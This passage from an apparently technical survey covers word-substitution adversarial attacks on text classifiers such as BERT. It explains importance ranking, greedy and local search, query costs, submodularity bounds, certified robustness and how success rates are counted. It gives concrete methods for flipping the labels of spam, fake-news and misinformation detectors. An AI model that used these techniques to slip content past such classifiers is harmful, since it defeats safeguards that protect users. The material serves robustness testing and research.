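| but | 0.85 | 0.05 | No replacement | 0 |
| start | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.03 ("beginning") | 0.004 |
| A | 0.89 | 0.01 | No replacement | 0 |
| slow | 0.96 | −0.06 | 0.02 ("sluggish") | 0.003 |

Ranking by deletion puts "wonderful" first. The two-case formula would raise its importance to 1.00, since deleting it flips the label, but the order would stay the same. The attack replaces "wonderful" with "marvellous", which barely helps, and then succeeds by changing "acting". With weighted saliency, the attack starts with "acting", and changing that word alone lowers the probability to 0.45 and flips the label.

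If each of the four replaceable words has ten candidates, the deletion ranking takes six queries and the two replacements take 20, a total of 26. Weighted saliency takes 46, because it tries all 40 candidates before choosing an order. It then needs no further queries, because the successful text is one of those it has already tried. Weighted saliency therefore uses 20 more queries but changes one fewer word.

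### How one-word scores mislead

Each of these scores measures a word's importance with all the other words in place. If a review says both "good" and "great", either word alone may be enough to support the prediction. Deleting either one may lower the probability from 0.95 to 0.93, while deleting both lowers it to 0.30. Each word gets an importance score of 0.02, so a trivial word with a score of 0.04 ranks above them.

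Using logits instead of probabilities would not solve this. A fall from 0.95 to 0.93 narrows the logit gap by about 0.36. If the two words' effects on the logit gap added up, deleting both words would leave the probability at 0.90. The fall to 0.30 comes from an interaction between the words, which testing words one at a time cannot detect.

*CRank* (Chen and Liu, 2021) gives an example from a small sentiment classifier, which labels the phrase "or doing last year's taxes with your ex-wife" with a confidence of 0.96. Masking "taxes" lowers this to 0.71, masking "year's" to 0.84 and masking "ex-wife" to 0.88. An attack that may change two words and ranks them by these drops masks "taxes" and "year's". The confidence falls only to 0.62, so the attack fails. Masking "taxes" and "ex-wife" instead lowers it to 0.49, which flips the label.

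Testing pairs of words would reveal such interactions, but a text of W words has W(W − 1)/2 pairs, which is 190 for a 20-word review and 23,005 for a 215-word review. *PivotAttack* (2026), a label-only attack, looks for sets of words that together support a prediction. It outperformed the attacks it was compared with under limited query budgets. Estimating the importance of each set takes many queries, so it builds the sets greedily and could still overlook a pair whose words look unimportant separately.

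### Ranking again after each edit

An attack can also recompute the ranking as it goes. In the phrase about taxes, once "taxes" is masked, masking "ex-wife" lowers the confidence by 0.22 and masking "year's" by only 0.09, so an attack that re-ranked the words would correctly choose "ex-wife" second. Re-ranking is less helpful for "good" and "great", because neither looks important until the attack has changed the other.

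Ranking the remaining words before each of k edits costs

W + (W − 1) + … + (W − k + 1) = kW − k(k − 1)/2

queries. Three edits to a 20-word review need 57 ranking queries instead of 20, and 15 edits to a 200-word review need 2,895 instead of 200.

Chen and Liu measured the benefit on two small neural classifiers, a convolutional network and an LSTM, for each of three datasets. Query counts are averages per successful attack.

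| Dataset (average length) | Success, ranked once | Success, re-ranked | Queries, ranked once | Queries, re-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews (17 words) | 75.9% | 80.9% | 23 | 27 |
| News (38 words) | 51.5% | 69.4% | 50 | 165 |
| Long film reviews (266 words) | 73.2% | 84.5% | 233 | 569 |

Re-ranking gained five points on short reviews for only four more queries, so it is clearly worth using there. The benefit may be smaller for synonym attacks. Chen and Liu altered characters so that the model no longer recognised the word, which has much the same effect as the mask used for ranking. A synonym can have a very different effect from a mask, so even an up-to-date ranking may put a word with no useful replacement first.

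Ebrahimi and colleagues made a similar trade-off with gradients. When generating training examples, they computed the gradient once and applied all the highest-ranked flips together, because this was faster. When testing the model, they used a beam search that computed new gradients after each flip.

### How much the order matters

Jin and colleagues tested their ranking by replacing it with a random order while changing the same share of words. The table shows BERT's accuracy after each attack.

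| Data | Before the attack | Ranked order | Random order | Share of words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 86.0% | 11.5% | 68.3% | 16.7% |
| News | 94.2% | 12.5% | 80.8% | 22.0% |
| SNLI sentence pairs | 89.4% | 4.0% | 59.2% | 18.5% |

The ranking can matter less to the success rate than these figures suggest. Yoo and colleagues also attacked BERT but let the search continue until it had tried every word, and their success rates for the five rankings were often close together. The numbers in brackets are average query counts.

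| Ranking | Film reviews, embedding synonyms | Film reviews, HowNet | Yelp, embedding synonyms | Yelp, HowNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown token | 17.8% (28) | 53.6% (58) | 33.2% (187) | 92.3% (344) |
| Deletion | 17.0% (29) | 53.6% (59) | 33.7% (189) | 91.9% (364) |
| Weighted saliency | 21.0% (41) | 73.6% (205) | 35.3% (259) | 95.1% (1,300) |
| Gradient norm | 19.8% (14) | 56.6% (46) | 33.2% (55) | 77.6% (189) |
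| Random order | 17.6% (12) | 48.8% (49) | 29.9% (61) | 72.3% (279) |

On film reviews with embedding synonyms, random order did as well as ranking words with the unknown token and used fewer than half as many queries. On Yelp with HowNet, random order did 20 points worse.

The limit on changed words explains much of the difference between the two studies. A limit of 16.7% allows about three changes in a 20-word review. If one particular word has to change, three random choices include it 15% of the time. If two particular words have to change, the chance falls to 1.6%. We would therefore expect random order to have a low success rate, and in Jin and colleagues' test it succeeded on about 21% of the reviews that BERT had labelled correctly. Without such a limit, a random search eventually reaches the important words too.

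The gap on Yelp with HowNet still needs explaining, because no explicit limit applied there. The constraint on sentence similarity probably limited the number of edits indirectly. Yoo and colleagues required a similarity of at least 0.9 between the edited and original texts in all their tests. Each edit to an unimportant word uses up some of the permitted difference, so the constraint may then reject edits that would have flipped the label. Suppose a review has 100 replaceable words, five of which matter, and the constraint allows about ten edits. A perfect ranking would reach all five important words, while a random order would on average reach one in every two reviews.

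The other results mostly fit this explanation. HowNet offers many replacements, and Yoo and colleagues did not apply a word-similarity constraint to them, so the sentence check did most of the filtering. For every model and dataset, the gap between the unknown-token ranking and random order was widest with HowNet, at 2.5 to 20 points, and was never more than 3.3 points with the other two sources of replacements. With embedding synonyms and a minimum word similarity of 0.9, most words have no permitted replacement, so an attack may run out of words before it uses up its budget.

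The WordNet result is harder to explain, because WordNet also had no word-similarity constraint, yet random order was only 1.4 points worse on Yelp. Its sentence check used a different encoder and may have been looser. In the successful attacks that Yoo and colleagues compared for quality, random order changed 11.2% of the words with WordNet and 7.5% with HowNet. A direct test would repeat the HowNet attacks without the sentence check. If random order then did as well as ranking the words by importance, the budget would be the cause of the gap.

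Ren and colleagues compared reading order, saliency order and PWWS in attacks without a sentence-similarity constraint, always choosing the replacement that lowered the correct label's probability most. On long film reviews, a convolutional network's accuracy fell from 86.6% to 10.0% with reading order, 9.6% with saliency and 5.5% with PWWS. Saliency was worse than reading order for two of the six pairs of model and dataset. PWWS lowered accuracy most for all six, by 1.6 to 9.5 percentage points more than the better of the other two. On the long reviews, it also changed only 3.8% of the convolutional network's input words, compared with 15.1% for reading order.

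In Yoo and colleagues' tests, PWWS had its largest advantage on film reviews with HowNet, where its success rate was 20 percentage points higher than that of unknown-token ranking. PWWS finds words that have a damaging replacement, so it wastes fewer edits on important words without one. But it used 205 queries, almost as many as full greedy search, which did slightly better.

The gradient ranking was less reliable. It matched the unknown-token ranking in several tests with much less computation, but on SNLI with HowNet it succeeded on 68.4% of inputs, compared with 82.6% for random order. *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (2025), which detects adversarial text, found that gradients were the best way to locate words an attack had already changed. Detection is a different task because the suspicious word doesn't need to have a useful replacement.

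Anyone testing a classifier can run the attack in random order as a control, which takes little compute. If it succeeds nearly as often as the ranked attack, a better ranking is unlikely to reveal many more vulnerable inputs, although it may still reduce the number of words changed. Even on the film reviews with embedding synonyms, the attack changed 10.1% of the words in random order and 9.4% when it ranked them using the unknown token.

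### Cheaper rankings

#### Reusing scores between texts

Deletion needs a new set of queries for every text, even if the same words appear in all of them. Chen and Liu's CRank method instead scores a word once and reuses the result. It places three masks on each side of the word and records the model's confidence in the label. Averaged over all the tests, it needed 25 queries instead of 102, and its success rate was 65.9% instead of 66.9%.

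CRank's success rate was one point lower than the standard ranking's on average, but it was ten points lower on long film reviews and eight points higher on news. Because CRank tests words in isolation, it should score both "good" and "great" as strong signals. But it gives "good" the same score even when "not" comes before it, so it can miss how a word works in a particular sentence. The experiments did not include transformers such as BERT, whose predictions may depend more on context.

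#### Learning from other queries

Li and Yang (2022), in *A Simple Yet Efficient Method for Adversarial Word-Substitute Attack*, reused the queries from earlier attacks. They trained a logistic regression to predict from a text's words whether the text had fooled the model, then ranked the words of new texts by the regression's coefficients. On long film reviews, this ranking reduced TextFooler's average queries from 1,134 to 430 and BERT's accuracy under attack from 13.6% to 12.1%, but the share of changed words rose from 6.1% to 8.7%. Each result also depends on the inputs attacked before it, so testers should keep the order of inputs fixed when comparing models.

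Explain2Attack trains a separate network, called a selector, to pick the words that a substitute classifier needs to label a text. It can then rank the words of a new text without querying the victim model. Hossam, Le and colleagues (2021), in *Improved and Efficient Text Adversarial Attacks Using Target Information*, trained the selector on the victim model's own predictions for 5,000 test texts. For one classifier of long film reviews, this reduced the average number of queries per attack from 402.5 to 382.6. Collecting the predictions takes at least 5,000 queries, so the method saves queries overall only after about 250 attacks. For two of the four classifiers tested, the average rose slightly.

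#### Hiding several words at once

LIME, a method for explaining individual predictions, can detect some of the interactions that deletion misses. It makes many copies of a text with different words hidden, fits a linear model to the predictions, and uses each word's coefficient as its importance. Suppose each copy has a 50% chance of hiding "good" and, independently, a 50% chance of hiding "great". Hiding "good" lowers the predicted probability by 0.02 if "great" is present and by 0.63 if it is absent. The average is 0.325, far above the trivial word's 0.04. LIME normally gives more weight to copies close to the original, which would reduce this advantage.

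*LimeAttack* (2023) applies the idea to label-only attacks, using about as many copies as the text has words. Hiding several words at once is especially useful in these attacks because removing a single word usually leaves the label unchanged, so the attacker learns nothing about that word's importance.

The evidence for LIME is weaker for attacks with access to the classifier's probabilities. In *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025) compared LIME with masking one word at a time and chose LIME for only three of 15 combinations of task and model. On a BERT fact-checking model, the attack succeeded on every input with either ranking. LIME's edited texts were slightly closer to the originals, but the attack needed 5,520 queries instead of 733. On a BERT rumour detector, the attack succeeded 70% of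 the time with LIME and 90% with masking, and LIME nearly tripled the queries. Fazla and colleagues had cut the number of altered copies LIME makes of each text from 5,000 to 500 to save queries, which may have been too few for rumour texts averaging 146 words. They based their choices on samples of only 10 to 50 texts.

Some new attacks still test words one at a time. *RL-ATTACK* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a model that proposes replacements, but chooses where to use them by dropping or masking each token and measuring the effect on the prediction.

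## Replacing words greedily, and where greedy search falls short

After ranking the words, TextFooler replaces them one at a time and never returns to a word it has already changed. This keeps the attack's computation low, but the attack may change more words than necessary or miss an adversarial example.

### TextFooler's loop

The algorithm that Jin and colleagues published removes stop words from the ranking and then repeats these steps:

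1. Take the next word and gather up to 50 of its nearest neighbours among the word vectors.
2. Discard neighbours that are a different part of speech.
3. Insert each remaining candidate into the current text and discard it if the sentence similarity is too low.
4. Query the victim model with every text that is left.
5. If any of these texts changes the label, return the one most similar to the original text.
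6. Otherwise, keep the candidate that gives the correct label the lowest probability, provided that this is lower than before, and continue with the next word.

If the words run out, the attack fails. Candidates rejected in steps 2 and 3 require no queries. The pseudocode compares each candidate with the current text in step 3, but in describing the method, Jin and colleagues say the comparison is with the original.

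The table shows the loop running on the invented review from the discussion of ranking, "A slow start but wonderful acting", assuming that three candidates for each word pass the filters.

| Query | Text sent to the model | Probability of "positive" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original review | 0.90 | Starting point |
| 2–7 | The review without each of its six words in turn | 0.40 to 0.96 | "wonderful" ranks first, "acting" second |
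| 8 | "wonderful" → "marvellous" | 0.84 | Lowest of the three, so the attack keeps it |
| 9 | "wonderful" → "fantastic" | 0.87 | Discarded |
| 10 | "wonderful" → "wondrous" | 0.91 | Discarded |
| 11 | "marvellous", and "acting" → "performing" | 0.41 | Label flips, similarity 0.88 |
| 12 | "marvellous", and "acting" → "performance" | 0.48 | Label flips, similarity 0.93 |
| 13 | "marvellous", and "acting" → "portrayal" | 0.62 | Label stays the same |

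The attack returns "A slow start but marvellous performance". "Performing" lowers the probability further, but TextFooler chooses by similarity among the replacements that flip the label. The ranking queries for "A" and "but" were wasted because the attack can't change stop words. A new implementation can remove stop words before ranking and get the same result.

Changing only "acting" to "performing" would have been enough, but TextFooler missed this one-word adversarial example because it had already changed "wonderful".

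### Full greedy search and its cost

Full greedy search tries every replacement at every position in each round and keeps the single best edit. If "start" and "slow" also have three candidates each, the first round takes 12 queries. The search finds "performing" in that round and stops after 13 queries, including the one for the original. TextFooler also takes 13 queries but changes two words instead of one.

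Longer texts make full greedy search far more expensive. With W words and T permitted replacements for each, ranked greedy search needs W queries for the ranking and T for each word it tries, so at most

W + WT

Full greedy search needs WT queries in its first round. If each word can change only once, the second round needs (W − 1)T, and so on. After k rounds the total is

T × [kW − k(k − 1)/2]

If the search has to change every word, k equals W and the total is TW(W + 1)/2 queries. The number of queries therefore grows with W²T, while for ranked greedy search it grows with WT. The next table assumes ten replacements per word and leaves out the query for the original text.

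| Text | Ranked greedy search | Full greedy search |
|---|---|---|
| 20 words, success after 3 edits | 50 | 570 |
| 20 words, every word changed | 220 | 2,100 |
| 200 words, success after 15 edits | 350 | 28,950 |
| 200 words, every word changed | 2,200 | 201,000 |

In tests on BERT by Yoo and colleagues, the extra queries sometimes raised the success rate substantially. On short film reviews with HowNet replacements, full greedy search succeeded on 78.6% of inputs with 214 queries, while the unknown-token ranking succeeded on 53.6% with 58 queries. On the longer Yelp reviews, full greedy search used more than ten times as many queries (3,668 against 344) and raised the success rate by less than one percentage point.

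Full greedy search did need fewer edits than ranked greedy search. On Yelp reviews that every tested search had attacked successfully using embedding synonyms, full greedy search changed 3.4% of the words and ranked greedy search changed 6.5%.

Full greedy search can even use fewer queries than greedy search that ranks the words first. On SNLI sentence pairs with embedding synonyms, it averaged seven queries against 22. Most words had no permitted replacement, so trying every replacement took fewer queries than ranking the words.

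Yang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Bigram and Unigram Based Text Attack via Adaptive Monotonic Heuristic Search*, proposed a compromise that finds the best replacement for each word once, using the original text. In each later round, the attack tries adding each remaining word's replacement to the edits already made and keeps the best combination. For three edits to a 20-word text with ten replacements per word, this takes 200 + 19 + 18 = 237 queries if the attack reuses its first results. It avoids replacing words in a fixed order, which Yang and colleagues found led to unnecessary replacements. But it keeps the same replacement for each word, even if an earlier edit has made another synonym more effective.

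### Why the result is small but not minimal

Even full greedy search can make more edits than it needs. Suppose the correct label starts at a probability of 0.98 in a two-label task, so the label flips once the probability has fallen by more than 0.48. Three edits are available, called a, b and c:

| Edits made | Fall in the correct label's probability | Label flips? |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.30 | No |
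| b | 0.25 | No |
| c | 0.25 | No |
| a and b | 0.42 | No |
| a and c | 0.42 | No |
| b and c | 0.50 | Yes |
| a, b and c | 0.54 | Yes |

Greedy search starts with edit a because it has the largest effect on its own. It then adds b or c, reaches 0.42, and still needs the third edit, although b and c together would have been enough. The effect of a overlaps with those of b and c, for example because a weakens evidence that each of them also weakens, while the effects of b and c add up.

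#### Restoring words afterwards

A final pass can remove some of the unnecessary replacements. It restores each original word in turn, queries the model, and keeps the original word if the label is still wrong. Here, undoing a leaves a fall of 0.50, so the label is still wrong. Undoing either of the others would leave a fall of only 0.42, which is too small, so the pass ends with b and c.

Checking once whether each of k changed words can be restored takes k queries. Repeating the pass until no more words can be restored takes at most k(k + 1)/2 queries, which is six for three edits and 120 for 15. The attack should also recheck its constraints, since a restored word may no longer agree grammatically with a changed neighbour.

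The pass can still leave more edits than necessary. In the review above, suppose "A slow start but wonderful performance" scores 0.53. Restoring either "wonderful" or "acting" then undoes the flip, so the pass keeps both edits. The one-word solution uses "performing", which TextFooler discarded in favour of a more similar text. A tester who cares most about the number of edits should run the pass on every text that flips the label in the last round before choosing by similarity.

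#### Undoing edits during the search

*Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2021) builds restoration into the search. In each round, its local search considers making a new edit, undoing an old one, or exchanging one edit for another. It makes whichever change raises the score most, and stops when the attack succeeds or no change raises it.

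Liu and colleagues replaced TextFooler's search with local search, kept the same replacements and constraints, and counted any result that changed more than 25% of the words as a failure. Against BERT on short film reviews, the success rate rose from 78.6% to 92.9%, and the average number of queries rose from 128 to 614. At least 14% of the reviews therefore had an adversarial example within the limit that ranked greedy search missed. Liu and colleagues also tested full greedy search and found it consistently less successful than local search, so trying every position doesn't explain the whole gain.

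Local search would still return three edits in the example with a, b and c. After a and b, exchanging a for c gives 0.50 but adding c gives 0.54, so the search adds c. The score measures progress towards a flip and doesn't penalize extra edits. If several changes flip the label in the same round, the search should choose the one that leaves the fewest edits.

### Diminishing returns and what they guarantee

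Let f(S) be the fall in the correct label's probability after a set of edits S. The function f is submodular if an edit never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller set inside it:

f(X ∪ {e}) − f(X) ≥ f(Y ∪ {e}) − f(Y), whenever X ⊆ Y and e is not in Y

This is the mathematical form of diminishing returns. In the example, edit a adds 0.30 on its own, 0.17 after b, and 0.04 after both b and c. Edit b adds 0.25 with or without c, which the definition also allows. All the other combinations satisfy the inequality too, so the example is submodular.

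If f is submodular and extra edits never reduce it, full greedy search has a guarantee. Let M be the largest fall that any k edits can produce. Adding all k of those edits to the current text would bring the fall to at least M. Because of diminishing returns, at least one of them must close 1/k of the remaining gap when added alone. Greedy search picks an edit that is at least as good, so each round multiplies the gap by 1 − 1/k or less. After k rounds,

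f(greedy) ≥ [1 − (1 − 1/k)^k] × M ≥ (1 − 1/e) × M ≈ 0.63 × M

For k = 2, the bound is 75% of the best possible score. In the example, greedy search reached 0.42 with two edits, which is 84% of the best pair's 0.50, so the guarantee holds.

The guarantee is about how far the score falls after a fixed number of edits, but a flip requires the score to pass a threshold. Here, reaching the threshold takes 96% of the fall that the best pair achieves, so a guarantee of 75% doesn't ensure success in two rounds. By the same argument, the score falls by at least (1 − 0.5^r) × 0.50 after r rounds. This bound first passes 0.48 at r = 5, so the theory guarantees a flip only within five edits, even though two suffice.

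The guarantee also assumes that making one edit never rules out another. In word replacement, choosing one synonym for a word excludes the others. Suppose one word has replacements p and q and another has replacement r. On its own, p lowers the probability by 0.26, and q and r lower it by 0.25 each. Together, p and r lower it by only 0.26, whereas q and r lower it by 0.50. Greedy search takes p, which blocks q, and ends with 52% of the best result. Liu and colleagues apply the 1 − 1/e figure to this setting as well, but greedy search falls below that figure in this example. The general guarantee for greedy search with one choice per word is half of the best result.

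Ranked greedy search has neither guarantee, because it fixes the order of the words in advance and may pass over the best available edit.

### What Lei and colleagues proved

Lei, Wu and colleagues (2019) showed in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* that finding the best set of replacements is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the length of the text. They also proved submodularity, or diminishing returns, for two simplified networks.

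One is a convolutional network, which applies filters to short windows of words and keeps each filter's highest value. An edit that raises a filter's value in one window makes a similar edit in another window less useful, because only the higher of the two counts. The proof requires that

- the network has no dropout or softmax layer,
- the windows do not overlap,
- the final layer has no negative weights, and
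- the attack uses only replacements that don't lower any filter's value.

The other is a recurrent network, which reads the words in order and updates a hidden state after each one. The hidden state must be a single number, and both the weight applied to the previous hidden state and the output weight must be positive. The activation function must be non-decreasing and concave, meaning that its slope never increases. The common ReLU function is not concave because its slope rises from 0 to 1.

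The theorem for the convolutional network needs another condition, that each word has at most one replacement. Lei and colleagues defined the score of a set of positions as the best score that any combination of replacements there can reach. Suppose word 1 can raise filters A and B by 1.2 each, or filters C and D by 1 each. Word 2 can raise only A, and word 3 only B, again by 1.2. If the output adds up the four filters, then:

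| Positions the attack may change | Best rise in the output |
|---|---|
| Word 1 | 2.4 |
| Words 1 and 2 | 3.2 |
| Words 1 and 3 | 3.2 |
| Words 1, 2 and 3 | 4.4 |

Replacing word 3 adds 0.8 when only word 1 has been replaced, but 1.2 when words 1 and 2 have both been replaced, so returns increase. The published proof fails because it treats the difference between two maxima as the maximum of the differences. The network still has diminishing returns if each replacement counts as a separate edit, so greedy search is still guaranteed to reach at least half of the optimal value.

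#### Gradient-guided greedy search

Lei and colleagues also designed a faster search for testers who have the model's weights. In each round, it computes the gradient for every word and selects the five with the largest gradient norms. It then tries combinations of replacements for those five words and keeps the one with the highest score. This can find edits that work only together, as long as all the words involved are among the five. If each of the five words had 15 possible replacements and could also stay unchanged, one round would cover 16⁵, or more than a million, texts, so the method relies on its filters to leave far fewer combinations.

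The table compares it with full greedy search and with a method that chooses replacements using only the gradient. The victim model is a convolutional network, and each attack could change up to 20% of the words.

| Task | Success, full greedy | Success, gradient alone | Success, gradient-guided greedy | Running time compared with full greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news | 28.4% | 12.8% | 45.4% | 21% |
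| Spam | 24.9% | 3.4% | 45.3% | 27% |
| Yelp reviews | 45.0% | 9.1% | 55.9% | 24% |

Gradient-guided search beat full greedy search by 11 to 20 points, although it considered only five words per round. Full greedy search chooses the best single edit at each step, so the difference suggests that combinations of edits matter even in this fairly simple network. Using the gradient alone worked poorly, which shows that its linear estimates are unreliable for whole-word changes.

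### How far the theory reaches transformers

Neither theorem covers transformers such as BERT, in which the effect of each word depends on the others through many layers. Liu and colleagues found a counterexample in a BERT classifier of film reviews. Replacing one word with "get" raised the probability of "negative" by 2.9 millionths on its own, and by 4.8 millionths after another word had been replaced with "cinema".

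Some departures from submodularity come from softmax, regardless of the network. Suppose that five edits each narrow a logit gap of 4.6 by 1. The probability of the correct label goes from 0.99 to 0.97, 0.93, 0.83, 0.65 and 0.40, so each edit lowers the probability more than the one before, even though the returns on the logit scale are constant. With two labels, greedy search makes the same choices on either scale, so a guarantee may hold for the logit gap when it fails for the probability. Softmax doesn't explain the BERT counterexample, though. The second replacement raised the logarithm of the probability by 0.11 on its own and by 0.16 after the first, so the two words did reinforce each other.

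Liu and colleagues also checked 100 texts for each of three models, and only one of the 300, a text for a recurrent network, had a submodular score. The other two models were BERT, tested on reviews, and a convolutional network, tested on news stories. These counts don't show how much greedy search loses in practice, because a single violation among all the possible combinations disqualifies a text.

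Yoo and colleagues suggested that attacks on transformers may be approximately submodular. Their results support this more in some settings than in others. On Yelp reviews with WordNet synonyms, full greedy search succeeded against BERT on 63.2% of inputs, compared with 74.9% for a population-based search.

Liu and colleagues proved a bound for local search that covers such cases by subtracting a penalty for the largest violation of diminishing returns. If there is no violation and some word has more than two replacements, local search reaches at least half of the best possible score. Larger violations weaken the bound, and calculating the penalty exactly requires checking an enormous number of combinations, so the bound is of little use for routine tests.

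### Recognising a failed search

When greedy search fails on an input, the record of its queries often indicates why.

| Cause | Sign in the record | Follow-up test |
|---|---|---|
| Too few candidates | The attack reaches the last word after very few queries | Count the permitted replacements for each word |
| Similarity used up early | The similarity check rejects more and more candidates as the attack continues | Repeat the attack with a looser threshold |
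| Edits that work only together | Scores vary, but no single edit has much effect | Try pairs of edits among the highest-ranked words |
| A flat score | Almost every query returns the same probability | Use logits |

When an attack fails because it has too few candidate replacements, we learn little about the model, since the attack hardly tested it. A programming error can also cause this kind of failure. The pseudocode that Yoo and colleagues give for ranked greedy search ends the whole search at the first word without a permitted replacement. This is presumably a slip, and an implementation should skip the word and continue.

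Greedy search ignores how much each edit reduces similarity, so it can reach the similarity limit too early. Suppose an attack may reduce similarity by at most 0.16 in total. Each edit in one group lowers the probability by 0.10 and similarity by 0.08, while each edit in another lowers the probability by 0.09 and similarity by 0.02. Greedy search makes two edits from the first group and stops, having lowered the probability by 0.20. Eight edits from the second group would have lowered it by 0.72 if their effects added up. Dividing each edit's gain by its loss of similarity would favour the second group. This problem affects attacks that compare each edited version with the original text, which TextAttack's implementation of TextFooler does not do.

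Even without a shared limit, the check makes the search change more words and use more queries. When Jin and colleagues removed it from the attack on long film reviews, the share of changed words fell from 6.1% to 4.0%, and the average number of queries fell from 1,134 to 884.

Greedy search can miss two edits that flip the label together but do nothing separately, because it scores one edit at a time. TextFooler also rejects any replacement that doesn't immediately lower the original label's probability, even if it would help after a later edit. Testing all pairs among ten words with ten replacements each takes 45 × 100 = 4,500 queries, which is practical for a sample of failed attacks on a model that the tester runs locally.

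When a model is overconfident, an edit can bring the text closer to misclassification without changing the reported score. If a service rounds probabilities to two decimal places, it returns 1.00 for any logit gap above about 5.3. An edit that narrows the gap from 9 to 6 is a third of the way to changing the label, but the score stays at 1.00. Even without this rounding, probabilities stored as the usual 32-bit numbers become exactly 1 at a gap of about 17. The ranking of edits is then arbitrary, and the attack may report that a model is robust when it is only very confident. Testers with access to the logits can use the gap itself as the score. They can also divide all logits by a constant such as 10 before softmax, which leaves the predicted labels unchanged.

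### Measuring the distance from the optimum

The only certain way to find the smallest successful edit is to rule out every smaller one. Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni did this for small search spaces in *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training* (2020). Their measure, exhaustive accuracy, counts an input as correct only if the model labels every permitted version correctly. Unlike accuracy under attack, it doesn't depend on how good the search is.

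The two measures can differ widely. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) compares HotFlip's gradient-based search with an exhaustive check on adversarially trained models. In one setting, accuracy was 74.9% under HotFlip but only 25.8% under the exhaustive check. In two others, the gap was two and four points. A model trained against one search method may learn to resist the edits that method finds but remain vulnerable to others.

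An exhaustive check needs a fixed list of permitted edits. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) notes that in the genetic attack by Alzantot and colleagues, changing one word could allow or forbid changes to others, so it defines the permitted replacements relative to the original sentence. TextFooler has a similar problem because its sentence check depends on the edits already made.

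#### Certified bounds

If the search space is too large to enumerate, a certificate can sometimes prove that it contains no adversarial example. Interval bound propagation, for example, calculates a range for each value inside the network, wide enough to cover every permitted input. If the correct label scores highest throughout the range of outputs, no permitted edit can change the prediction. The ranges are wider than necessary, so the method may fail to certify a text that is safe. Certified accuracy is thus a lower bound on the true robust accuracy, and accuracy under attack is an upper bound. If a model has 60% accuracy under a greedy attack and 45% certified accuracy, a perfect search over the same edits would leave its accuracy between 45% and 60%.

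In *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation*, La Malfa, Wu and colleagues (2020) applied the same idea to individual texts. The maximal safe radius is the distance, measured between word vectors, from a text to the nearest point where the model's label changes. Computing it exactly is NP-hard, so they computed upper and lower bounds. Any successful attack gives an upper bound, and they searched for tight ones with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores the most promising combinations of edits first. They obtained the lower bound from certificates for convolutional and recurrent networks. For some long film reviews, they proved that replacing any single word, even with an unrelated one, could not change a convolutional network's label.

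A tester could use such a bracket to judge a greedy attack. If the attack's adversarial example is at distance 0.5 and the certified radius is 0.4, the example is at most 25% further from the original than necessary. But the lower bound also covers points between the words' vectors that correspond to no actual word, so a wide bracket may be due to a loose certificate rather than a weak attack. The distance also differs from the number of edits, since two small changes can leave the text closer to the original than one large change.

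La Malfa and colleagues did not test transformers. Zhang and colleagues mention a 2020 method for verifying transformers, and *SAFER* (2020) presents a form of certification that doesn't depend on the model's structure.

#### A check for short texts

For short texts, a tester can measure how many unnecessary edits greedy search makes. If it made three edits to a 20-word review with ten possible replacements per word, the tester can check all 19,200 versions with one or two changed words to see whether fewer edits would have worked. Checking 50 such reviews takes 960,000 predictions, or 16 minutes at a thousand per second. If one or two edits are enough for 20 of the 50, greedy search made more edits than necessary in 40% of the sample.

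A 200-word review has almost two million versions with two changed words, so checking them all is rarely practical. The tester can instead try all combinations of the words that the attack changed and a few others near the top of the ranking. If this search finds a solution with fewer changes, the attack's result wasn't minimal. If it doesn't, such a solution may still exist among the combinations that weren't tried.

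## Measuring success, perturbation size and cost

Papers usually measure an attack by its success rate, the percentage of words it perturbs and the number of queries it makes. These measures have hardly changed since 2019, and *RL-ATTACK* still used them in November 2026. But papers average them over different sets of inputs, which can change a result by more than the difference between two attacks' results.

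### Converting success rate into after-attack accuracy

Papers report success either as the attack success rate or as after-attack accuracy, which is the victim model's accuracy once every successful adversarial example has replaced its original. If A₀ is the accuracy before the attack, A₁ is the accuracy after it, and the attack runs only on inputs that the model labels correctly, then

success rate = (A₀ − A₁) / A₀

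A₁ = A₀ × (1 − success rate)

TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy on short film reviews from 86.0% to 11.5%, so its success rate was (86.0 − 11.5)/86.0 = 86.6%. Morris and colleagues give the same figure.

After-attack accuracy and attack success rate can rank models differently. Suppose an attack reduces one model's accuracy from 95% to 40% and another's from 80% to 40%. Both models have the same after-attack accuracy, but the success rate is 58% against the first and 50% against the second. The success rate better measures how easily edits overturn a correct prediction, but someone who wants to know how well a system would work under attack would learn more from after-attack accuracy.

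#### Which inputs count

Jin and colleagues attacked a sample of 1,000 reviews, of which BERT labelled 860 correctly. TextFooler changed the prediction on 745 of those. The table compares the success rates of TextFooler and an invented weak attack that changes 43 predictions, under different ways of counting the other 140 reviews.

| Counting rule | TextFooler | Weak attack |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out misclassified inputs | 86.6% | 5.0% |
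| Include them as failures | 74.5% | 4.3% |
| Include them as successes | 88.5% | 18.3% |

The choice of rule matters most for weak attacks and robust models, because the model's ordinary errors can then outnumber the attack's successes. *Evaluating LLMs Robustness in Less Resourced Languages with Proxy Models* (2025) gives a formula that follows the first rule. Jin and colleagues' figures also follow the first rule, although they describe their rate as wrong predictions divided by all adversarial examples, which sounds like the third. On SNLI, they report 95.8% for a model whose accuracy fell from 84.3% to 3.5%, whereas the third rule would give 96.5%.

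*Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion, 2023) introduced BODEGA, a benchmark for attacks on misinformation detectors. Its untargeted attacks also run on misclassified inputs, and any change of prediction counts as a success, even one that corrects an error.

Another complication is that language models may refuse to answer. *PivotAttack* excludes inputs that a model refused. If a model refuses 20 of 100 inputs and the attack succeeds on 40 of the rest, the success rate is 50% when refusals are excluded and 40% when they are included.

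### Measuring the size of an edit

| Measure | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbed word percentage | The share of words changed | Changing "good" to "bad" counts the same as changing it to "great" |
| Number of changed words | The absolute amount of editing | Three changes matter more in a text of five words than in one of 500 |
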